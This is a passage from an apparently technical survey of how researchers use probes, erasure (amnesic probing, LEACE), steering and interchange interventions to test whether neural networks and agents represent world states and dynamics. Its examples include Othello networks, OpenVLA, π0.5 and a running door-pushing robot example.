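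The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which is when decoding the state is least informative. If the input gives the door's position directly, as with the switch on the door frame, a probe on the next few layers will almost certainly succeed, whatever the network has learned. Decoding the door's state is more informative when the robot has only clues about it. But the result is then relevant to Nayebi's theorem about memory, and it still doesn't show that the robot has a transition function.

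### Why a probe cannot simply look for the 0.7

Suppose a researcher probes for the dynamics instead, and labels every recording with the probability that a push opens the shut door, which is always 0.7. A linear probe can make no errors by setting all its weights to zero and its constant to 0.7. It would do equally well on an untrained network or on random noise. A constant has an entropy of 0 bits, so the activations can't provide any information about it. If the robot has learned the number, it is probably in the network's weights, which the probe doesn't read.

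Training the probe to predict the next state doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the probe receives the activations and an action, and returns the probability that the door will be open next. The correct probabilities are the four in the transition table: 0.7, 1, 0 and 0. If the activations reveal whether the door is open, the probe can learn these four numbers from its own training data. It would then give the correct probabilities even for a robot that had learned nothing about pushing or pulling.

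One remedy is to vary the dynamics. Suppose pushing works 30% of the time in half of the buildings and 70% in the other half, and the buildings look alike. No single constant is right for both halves, so the probe has to decode from the activations which kind of building the robot is in. ForkWorld met this condition by swapping the controls in half of the episodes.

The evidence the robot has seen limits how accurate any probe can be. The best possible accuracy is 50% before the first push and 70% after one push. If seven of the first ten pushes have opened the door, the odds are about 30 to 1 that pushing works 70% of the time in this building. A probe's failure early in an episode therefore does not count against the robot.

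Even then, the probe may compute part of what it decodes, as it can with a verbatim log. If the robot only lists the results of its pushes, a linear probe can average them to get the success rate. The same probe would work on the raw history, so the success rate would not count as learned in the sense of Li and colleagues.

Another remedy is to test whether the probe can predict the results of actions that the robot doesn't take. A robot that always wants the door open never pulls, so a probe can predict what happens in recordings of that robot without any information about pulling. A probe can also predict that the door will be shut by detecting that the robot plans to shut it. Asking what would happen if the robot did the opposite removes that shortcut, but the researcher needs a simulator or a resettable environment to obtain the answers.

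Testing a probe on untaken actions doesn't by itself stop it from learning the four numbers. The most convincing design combines the two remedies by testing the probe on actions the robot would not have taken, in buildings whose dynamics differ from those in the probe's training data. A researcher can also edit the decoded dynamics and check whether the agent's predicted trajectory changes accordingly, as discussed in "Interventions that test whether decoded information affects decisions".

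The researcher must also choose whether to label the probe's data with the true dynamics or the agent's own estimate of them. Richens and colleagues recover the true dynamics because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment. If the agent is instead nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm returns that model, including its mistakes. For example, a robot whose first few pushes all failed may reasonably estimate a success rate of 30% in a building where the true rate is 70%. A probe that correctly decoded the robot's estimate would be marked wrong if the labels were the true rates.

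### Which parts of the state a language model keeps

Before researchers turned to the dynamics, some asked how much of the state a network needs to keep. Li, Cao and Cheung, in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), borrowed the theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning. An abstraction merges states that are equivalent for some purpose, and they compared three kinds:

- One merges states only if they give the same rewards and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities, so it preserves the dynamics.
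- A coarser one preserves how much future reward each action can bring, but not what the action leads to.
- The coarsest preserves only the best action. For a robot that just wants the door open, it merges "open" and "shut", since pushing is best in both.

Li, Cao and Cheung tested language models on a planning task in which an agent moves objects between containers. The prompt describes the current arrangement and the desired one, and the model has to list the moves. In one version of the task, Llama 2 13B solved 3% of the problems with only examples in the prompt and 88% after fine-tuning. The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict facts about the task from the activations the model uses to choose its next action.

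In the models that did well, the facts needed for the current goal, such as which object to handle next, were easier to recover than the facts needed to predict the effects of arbitrary moves, such as the location of every object. This experiment tests which parts of the state the activations contain, but it doesn't test for the dynamics, because the rules for moving objects are the same in every problem. The complete description remains in the prompt, where the model can access it again, so a fact missing from these activations may still be available elsewhere in the network.

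The finding is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which doesn't require any single run to contain the dynamics.

The study suggests another reason that probes succeed on Othello. Most of the board can be inferred from the set of legal moves, and the network is trained to predict legal moves. The activations may therefore contain the board only because the task requires nearly all of it.

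The later paper *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the abstraction explicit. It uses programs to convert the text of an agent's interactions into a few lasting variables, which again describe the state. For one household task, these include the agent's location, the places it has already searched and what it is carrying. When the researchers hid groups of variables from the policy, its success fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 percentage points.

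### Predicting the next scene in OpenVLA

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), Molinari, Nevali and colleagues looked for dynamics in the robot policy described in the first section. They considered decoding the visible scene trivial, since the network receives it as input, and predicting the next scene nearly as trivial, because one arm movement changes little. They therefore probed for the change from one scene to the next.

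They averaged the network's embedding of each camera image over all parts of the image, which gave one vector e_t for each time step t. The target of the probe was the transition vector

Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t,

the difference between the scene now and the scene K steps later. They used 400 episodes with 66,931 steps in total, from four sets of tasks, and trained linear and small nonlinear probes on four layers. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the embedding e_t alone.

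Across the four sets of tasks, the best probes reached an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty steps ahead. Some of these probes received the embedding as well as the activations. The longer intervals were easier partly because random variation dominates the change over a single step. Probes with access to the activations beat the baseline for every set of tasks and every interval. Molinari and colleagues found little evidence of the same ability in an early version of OpenVLA.

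The activations thus contain information about what will happen that the probes couldn't get from the embedding. They may show which way the arm is about to move, and the baseline lacks that information. A robot that has started to reach for a cup will probably be holding it thirty steps later, so detecting the reach is enough to predict much of the change. Molinari and colleagues describe the result as an implicit world model, but the experiment only tests the dynamics that follow from the robot's own policy. The probe never has to predict the effects of actions the robot would not choose, which the transition function also covers.

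### Predicting what an action causes

The most direct test of what a network retains about the effects of actions is in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026). They stop all learning, then ask which variable an action directly changes, under what conditions, to what value and after what delay.

They first prove that an agent can perform perfectly without retaining the answers. In one hall, a button opens the door. In another, the button turns on a lamp, and a light sensor opens the door whenever the lamp is on. A robot rewarded for an open door gets the same reward for the same actions in both halls. If it learns only from that reward, no probe of its activations can tell the halls apart. If both halls are equally likely, a probe for what the button changes directly will be wrong half the time.

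Zhang and colleagues then compared several learning methods on the same recordings from small artificial worlds. One was a latent world model, a network that compresses its observations and predicts the next ones. It predicted the next bit with an accuracy of 0.905, but when they decoded from it which actions directly affect which variables, the F1 score was only 0.24. F1 combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the decoder finds, and 1 is perfect. The decoder reported an average of about 49 false links. A method they designed to record causal links scored 0.79, with about one false link.

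Some of the false links led to readouts, variables that merely copy another variable. In the earlier example of the hall light that is on exactly when the door is open, "pushing turns on the light" is a good prediction, but pushing may not affect the light directly. The transition function doesn't determine whether an effect is direct, so this kind of error doesn't show that a network lacks a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues. But readouts explain only part of the low score, since F1 rose only to 0.32 when the researchers removed all known readouts before scoring. Even so, the result applies to the decoders they tried, and another might recover more.

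A second experiment meets the condition that the dynamics vary. Zhang and colleagues gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct written records of experiments in different artificial worlds, with random names for the actions and variables. They trained probes on 12 families of worlds and tested them on six others:

| Method | New families | Same, with new names | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
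| Linear probe, last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| Nonlinear probe, last layer | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| Text of the question only | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| Fixed rule applied to the record | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe did much better than a classifier that saw only the question, so the activations contained information about how each world worked. But its score fell close to chance when effects came after a different delay. The nonlinear probe did worse than chance in that test, presumably because it relied on a pattern that the change had reversed. The fixed rule shows that the records still contained the answers. A high score on familiar kinds of dynamics is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a general representation of dynamics.

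Zhang and colleagues also tested predictions about untaken actions, using TD-MPC2, a controller for simulated robots with a built-in model of the dynamics. From a saved state, they made small changes to the action in two opposite directions and measured how the results differed up to four steps later. A nonlinear decoder predicted the sign of the main effect correctly in 91.9% of cases. When the researchers reversed one of the robot's motors without retraining the network, accuracy for that motor fell to 5.7%. Random guesses would have been right about half the time, so the predictions still followed the old dynamics. However, the decoder may have learned some of those dynamics itself, since it had trained on 900 measured responses and also received the direction of each change.

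### What a network learns from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) measure a network's inductive bias, the kinds of patterns it tends to learn from limited data, rather than testing the state or the dynamics directly. They reason that a network with a model of the world should generalise in line with that model when it learns something new.

For the robot in the dark hallway, the histories "pushed, and the door moved" and "pulled and felt nothing, then pushed, and the door moved" both end with an open door. The researcher gives each state an arbitrary label, say 1 for open and 0 for shut, and fine-tunes the network on a few labelled histories. If the network's bias follows the state of the door, it should give both histories the same label. The researcher repeats this with many random labellings and computes two scores. One measures how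 consistently the network gives the same answer for histories that end in the same state. The other measures how well it separates histories that end in different states. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its R² was above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which depends only on the two masses and the distance between planet and sun, but the predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that fitted the predicted strength of the force and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, none of which resembled Newton's law. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true state.

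The scores for Othello were also low:

| Network | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) trained on Othello | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Untrained LSTM | 0.438 | 0.681 |

All the trained networks chose legal moves about 90% of the time. Yet training on the game made the transformer no better at treating equivalent histories alike, and worse at separating different boards. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still produced a position with exactly the right legal moves. This fits Li, Cao and Cheung's suspicion that such networks keep what the task requires.

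Low scores are consistent with the successful Othello probes, because a network's activations may contain the whole board even though fine-tuning relies on the legal moves first. They are also consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which doesn't cover what an agent would learn from new data, and the planetary network isn't an agent. The scores are more relevant to the conjecture about a separable model component. If other parts of the network could query such a component for any purpose, new facts about the state should be easy to learn, and these networks learned them badly.

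### Asking about the environment through behaviour

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for dynamics without using activations. In its protocol, WorldTest, an agent explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no reward. It then faces a task in a modified version of the environment and is scored only on its behaviour. The agent knows the type of task in advance but not the details.

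The benchmark has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in all. In one type of task, the agent picks the missing part of a picture from six options. In another, it has to reach a given arrangement of objects. In the third, the agent has to say when one of the rules changes. To detect a change in the door's rule, the robot must know what the door normally does. If a push shuts an open door, the rule has certainly changed, but if a push fails to open a shut door, that doesn't prove a change, since it happens 30% of the time under the normal rule.

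Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. People did better in every environment and on every type of task. The comparison somewhat favoured people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The models also explored differently. Resets to the starting state made up about an eighth of the distinct actions people tried, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people used resets to test hypotheses, and that the models often kept their original rules despite seeing evidence against them.

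WorldTest is closer to the theorem of Richens and colleagues than any of the probing experiments are, because in both the evidence that an agent knows the dynamics is its behaviour. A memorised table is also a less plausible explanation for success on WorldTest, because the agent has to explore before it knows exactly what the task will be. But a low score may result from poor exploration or planning rather than a poor model, and a high score wouldn't show where in the network the model is.

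## Interventions that test whether decoded information affects decisions

An intervention can locate information in a network and test whether the agent uses it. The researcher changes some activations while the network is running and checks whether the agent then behaves as predicted.

The table shows three kinds of intervention on a robot whose goal is to reverse the door's position, so it pushes a shut door and pulls an open one.

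| Test | What the researcher changes | Prediction if the robot uses the door's state | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Erases whatever a probe can read about the door | The robot chooses correctly only about half the time | The loss of success, compared with erasing something random |
| Steering | With the door shut, shifts the activations until the probe's answer is "open" | The robot pulls instead of pushing | How often the action changes as predicted |
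| Interchange | With the door shut, overwrites part of the activations with their values from a run where the door was open | The robot pulls instead of pushing | The share of pairs of runs in which the action matches the prediction |

### Removing what a probe can read

If a network uses a property, it should do worse without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on the activations that BERT uses to predict words. Their procedure has three steps:

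1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the directions in the activations that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word after the removal. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

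| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

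Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the drop in the network's word accuracy when the probed information was removed. The probe for named entities was only 7 percentage points more accurate than guessing, yet removing that information lowered word accuracy by 11 points. The probe for the start of a phrase was 26 points more accurate than guessing, but removing that information did not lower word accuracy. The researchers suggest that the network may have finished using phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

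The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 of 768 dimensions and deleting random dimensions was almost as destructive. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered for the other properties, but for grammatical relations it rose only to 74%, so the procedure had erased other information too.

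In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found the smallest edit to activations that stops linear probes from decoding a label. They proved that, for any convex loss, including the usual one for training probes, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every label. A linear probe's average output over all open-door recordings equals its output for the average open-door activations. With a convex loss, replacing the individual outputs with their average cannot raise the loss. If the open and shut averages are the same, the probe therefore does no better than a constant guess.

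Their edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation vector, W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions that then correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose one of the robot's activations is d + b, where d is +1 for an open door and −1 for a shut one, and b is the brightness of the hall, which varies between −1 and 1 with an average of zero. A second activation is b alone. Setting the first activation to zero would erase both the information about the door and one of the two copies of the brightness. LEACE replaces the first activation with b, so it removes only the information about the door. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the common way of steering a concept out of a network is the special case of LEACE in which the activations are already uncorrelated and have equal variance and an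 average of zero.

The size of the edit affects the conclusions. To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The older procedure removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still predict parts of speech better than chance. The older procedure damaged word prediction most in layer 6. LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most in layer 11, although linear probes predict parts of speech best in earlier layers.

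Belrose and colleagues also erased information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so relying on that method would have greatly exaggerated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

### When removal has no effect

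A removal test can also miss information that the network uses. In the earlier example with two stored bits, the door is open exactly when the bits differ. Each bit averages ½ whether the door is open or shut, so LEACE leaves both unchanged and the robot still acts perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing all nonlinear information about a property without wider damage is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

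*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even after linear erasure makes the class averages equal, a linear score can still rank examples informatively. Suppose an activation is always 0 when the door is shut. When the door is open, it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are zero, yet the activation ranks an open-door recording above a shut-door one 90% of the time.

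If an edit really makes the robot's memory the same after two histories that call for different bets, Nayebi's memory theorem applies to the edited robot, and its regret must rise. In the dark hallway, the average regret on the bet about the next push would be at least 0.29. If the robot still bets well, either the erasure was incomplete or the robot could get the information from somewhere else.

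### Steering along a probe's direction

Steering makes a more specific prediction than removal, since almost any damage to a network can lower its performance but few edits would produce one particular wrong action. For a linear probe with weights w, the edit is

h′ = h + ((t − p) / ‖w‖²) w,

where p is the probe's current reading and t is the reading the researcher wants. This changes the reading to exactly t.

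A successful edit may have changed the robot's planned action instead of its representation of the door. As with probes, testing under a second goal can distinguish the two. If the door is shut, an edit that makes the robot act as if it were open should change a push into a pull when the goal is to reverse the door's position, and a pull into a push when the goal is to leave the door as it is. An edit that always makes the robot pull would fail under the second goal.

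### Steering the Othello network

The best-known use of steering to test for a world model is on a network that predicts moves in Othello. The game is played on 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs. Because legality depends on the colours of the discs on the board, changing the colour of one disc can change which moves are legal.

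Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the move sequences of 20 million Othello games of random legal play. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they trained it without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not merely memorised games.

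Their nonlinear probes misread only 1.7% of squares in the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes misread at least 20%. To test whether the network used the board, they picked a square, chose a new colour for its disc, and adjusted the activations x step by step:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

Here L is the probe's loss with the altered board as the correct answer, and α is the step size. The update works like a step of probe training, except that it changes the activations and keeps the probe fixed.

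The researchers repeated the edit in several successive layers because later layers also use unedited information about earlier moves. In one example, the network again represented the disc in its original colour one layer after the first edit.

The researchers compared the N legal moves on each altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an edit. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without an edit. The network cannot have memorised the right moves for these boards, since none of them could have occurred in training.

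Editing one square at a time also showed which squares a prediction depended on. For the network trained on random play, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. The predictions of a second network, trained on championship games, depended on many other squares as well, as one would expect if it was predicting good moves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. Linear probes classified at most 75% of squares correctly when the labels were black, white or empty, but 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so a disc's colour depends on whose disc it is and whose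 turn it is, just as the door's position depended on two stored bits.

The linear version makes the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in each layer and averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the vector for "empty" to erase a disc averaged 0.02 errors.

They also found a direction that records which discs the latest move turned over. Subtracting it for one disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This is the closest the Othello experiments come to the dynamics. However, the direction records only what one move did, while the transition function covers the effects of every move. The network also has no goal. The section "What probes and interventions have found in trained agents" covers networks that plan.

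### General rules or local shortcuts

If the network always computed the board state before applying the rules, the board state would be correct in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer in which a probe decoded all 64 squares correctly with the first in which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were often all legal in an earlier layer than the one where the probe decoded the full board, and this became more common towards the end.

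Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game. Few squares are then empty, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network might need only a few facts about a square's neighbours. But the network's representation of the board still affected its predictions, since editing it in 1,000 late positions left an average of only 0.11 errors. The network may therefore have several ways of finding legal moves, only some of which use the whole board.

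This fits the more general hypothesis in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a network's competence is often spread over many fragments, each reliable only locally. However, the order of the layers is indirect evidence, since none of these experiments isolated a shortcut and switched it off. A successful edit shows that a representation affects the output, but other routes to the same output may also exist.

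### Copying a variable from one run to another

Steering can push activations to values that the network would never produce by itself. An interchange intervention instead uses values from a real run. The researcher runs the network on a source input, saves some of its activations, and writes them into a run on a base input.

To predict the result, the researcher needs a hypothesis about the whole computation. For the robot, it might be a simple algorithm that first determines whether the door is open and then combines the answer with the goal to choose an action. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define when such an algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network N. For every input x and every intervention that sets internal variables I to values i,

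τ(N_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x)),

where τ translates the network's inputs, activations and outputs into the terms of the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

Real networks rarely meet this condition perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy. For one variable V of the algorithm and the part Z of the activations that supposedly carries it, the formula is

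IIA = (1/|X|²) Σ 1[ τ(N_{Z←Z(s)}(b)) = H_{V←V(s)}(τ(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a base input b and a source input s from a set X, and the bracket counts 1 if the two sides agree and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the door is open or shut and the goal is either to reverse its position or to leave it alone. That makes four inputs and 16 pairs of base and source runs. If Z carries exactly the door's state, the robot combines the source's door with the base's goal, and all 16 actions match the prediction. If Z carries the planned action instead, the robot repeats its action from the source run, which matches the prediction only in the 8 pairs where the two goals are the same. Accuracy is also 8/16 if Z carries nothing that the robot uses, so a score of 0.5 can't distinguish these last two cases.

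### Searching for the right part to copy

The result also depends on how the researcher divides up the activations. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. Its two activations are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers yes if their sum exceeds 1.8. Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), and suppose that h₁ carries the first input. Copying it should turn the base into (1, 1) and the answer into yes. But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is no. This is the only failure among the 16 pairs, for an accuracy of 0.94.

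The two activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the output is correct for all 16 pairs. Distributed alignment search, the method of Geiger and colleagues, searches for such a rotation by gradient descent while the network stays frozen. The coordinates that the researcher doesn't copy keep their values from the base run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that some of these coordinates hold activity that plays no part in the algorithm.

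Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or different in both. They found a rotation with an accuracy of 1.00 for an algorithm that first tests each pair for equality. Without a rotation, the highest accuracy was 0.73. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object would also solve the task, but its accuracy never exceeded 0.55. The interchange test thus distinguished between two algorithms that produce the same outputs.

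In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The accuracy was 1.00 for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But they could also split the same activations into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. So despite the perfect score, the network had stored the two words there but had not yet computed how they were related.

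The same could happen with an agent that keeps a verbatim log. Copying the whole log from a run where the door is open would change the agent's action as the hypothesis predicts, even though the log contains no statement that the door is open. To detect this, the researcher has to test whether smaller parts of the copied activations record individual events.

The search can also succeed too easily. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. When the hidden layer was much larger than the input, the search still found rotations that raised the accuracy. Without limits on the translation τ, one could match almost any network to any algorithm, as "When a successful intervention proves too little" explains.

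### The direction a probe reads and the direction a network uses

A probe's weights w need not point in the direction the activations move when the fact changes, though steering along w assumes they do. In the robot example, the activations are d + b and b. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the brightness and leaves d, so w = (1, −1). When the door opens, the first activation rises by 2 and the second stays the same. Steering the probe's reading from −1 to +1 along w instead raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1.

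Suppose the robot treats the door as open whenever the first activation is positive, which is always correct because b is between −1 and 1. After the edit, the first activation equals b, so if the hall is equally often bright and dim, the robot treats the door as open only half the time. Any part of the network that reads the second activation also receives a value that indicates a darker hall. The steering test therefore fails half the time, even though the probe is perfectly accurate and the robot does use the door's state.

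In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a related gap in a real network, the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When the prompt told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, a probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a sum of a few features out of 16,384. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that varies with the input, so the probe's reading is approximately Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ) plus a constant. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in fᵢ. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

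They then subtracted various sets of features from the activations. All the outputs remained valid answers.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The entire probe direction | 18.1 | |
| 16 features chosen by both alignment and strength | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
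| 16 features the answer was most sensitive to | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Editing the features best aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output three times as much as editing the features near the top of both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The best-aligned features also made up a larger part of the activations, so their weaker effect on answers wasn't due to a smaller edit.

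The probe direction as a whole affected the answers, but the important features could not be identified from the probe's weights alone, because a feature can align closely with the probe and still rarely be active. Removing a set of features chosen partly by activation strength had almost as much effect as removing the whole direction. Tiwari and colleagues tested mainly one model, layer and task, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

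It is also unclear what the influential features represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and lowered the share of factually correct answers from 40% to 33%. A feature that only favours the word "True" could have this effect, just as an edit could make a robot pull without changing what it registers about the door.

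### Checking the edit itself

An intervention can fail because the network doesn't use the information or because the edit didn't do what the researcher intended. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2025) separates these possibilities by scoring the edit from 0 to 1 for completeness and for selectivity. Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties.

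Both scores come from separate probes that the researcher trains for checking. Suppose an edit to the door lowers such a probe's probability that the hall light is on from 0.8 to 0.5. The shift is 0.3, and the largest possible shift from 0.8 is 0.8, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63.

Canby and colleagues combine completeness C and selectivity S into a reliability score,

R = 2CS / (C + S).

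This harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but with a completeness of 0.1 its reliability would be only 0.18. Completeness and selectivity often conflict. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a more powerful edit may erase or change a property more completely but also do more collateral damage, and a change in behaviour could then be due to either the intended edit or the damage.

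*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used these scores to compare four editing methods on two language models. The paper's own method had perfect completeness scores and was usually the most reliable, although a simpler gradient-based edit was more selective on one set of tests. High scores show that an edit changed the right readings, but not that the network's behaviour depends on those readings.

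### From decodable to steerable

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, set out a scale for robot policies with three levels.

| Level | What it requires | For the door |
|---|---|---|
| Weak decodability | A linear probe works on new recordings of the familiar kind | The probe is accurate in the hallway where it trained |
| Strong decodability | The same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when the researcher changes the inputs that determine the fact | When the researcher opens the door and changes nothing else, the probe's answer changes too |
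| Steerability | An edit along the probe's direction produces the actions that a real change would | With the door shut, the edited robot acts as it would if the door were open |

They measure steerability as the average difference between the edited network's distribution of actions and the unedited network's distribution in the situation the edit is meant to imitate. An edit that merely disturbs the robot would score badly.

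Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the scale to π0.5, a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They probed for task progress, defined as the fraction of the attempt still to come. A linear probe on the first layer reached an R² of 0.95. When they changed the object in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", the probe's output barely changed, although the robot had made no progress on the new task. Task progress was therefore weakly but not strongly decodable with that probe.

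A second probe, on a later layer, did respond to the changed instruction, but its R² on ordinary recordings was only 0.33. It had also trained on examples with changed instructions, so its success is weaker evidence than the definition of strong decodability requires.

Bhardwaj and colleagues edited only the first layer, shifting the progress decoded from it forward by a fifth of the task. Probes on later layers detected no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable. But editing several layers might have worked, because in Othello the network could undo an edit to one layer by using unedited information.

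### One edit, a whole trajectory

If the theorems lead us to expect a model of what follows an action, a change in the next action is a modest result. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, require a single edit to switch a network to an entirely different trajectory. They trained a recurrent network with 192 internal numbers to simulate two discs that move and collide in a box. The network is meant to approximate a transition function, though it is not an agent.

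The test changes one disc's velocity inside the network, then has the network predict the next 12 steps without further observations or edits. These predictions must match the true simulator's output after the same velocity change. The edit must also produce a closer match than no edit, a random edit of the same size, and an edit meant for the other disc or another time.

To construct the edit, Liu and Chen compared the network's internal state with and without a change of velocity in 1,024 training examples. They kept the few directions that accounted for most of the difference (four were enough) and fitted a linear rule that computes an edit along those directions from the current state and the desired change. They then tested the procedure on three newly trained networks, requiring at least 80% of individual cases to succeed both with and without collisions. It passed on two networks.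 On the third, it succeeded in 97% of cases with collisions but only 71% without.

Without the controls, the edits to a disc's position would have looked successful, because the predicted trajectories passed the basic accuracy test every time. But they also passed with no edit and with random edits, and the intended edit failed the comparison with edits to the wrong disc.

Liu and Chen estimate that only 2–3% of the effect remained within the four directions after one step, and that the rest had spread through the network's other activations. The four directions are therefore not a separate store of velocity. A small edit can control a long prediction even if the network has no separable model component where the edit is made.

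Changing a disc's velocity also changes only the state from which the network continues, not its dynamics. To test an agent's dynamics, the researcher could use the buildings where pushing works either 30% or 70% of the time. Once the robot has pushed often enough to find out which kind of building it is in, the researcher would copy the activations that seem to carry this fact from a run in a 70% building into a run in a 30% building. The robot should then choose the door over the corridor that is clear 60% of the time. If offered the eleven bets on ten attempts, it should switch to "at most k" at k = 7 instead of k = 3, which would raise the extracted probability from 0.25 to 0.65. Copying the corresponding activations from another 30% building should change neither result.

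## When a successful intervention proves too little

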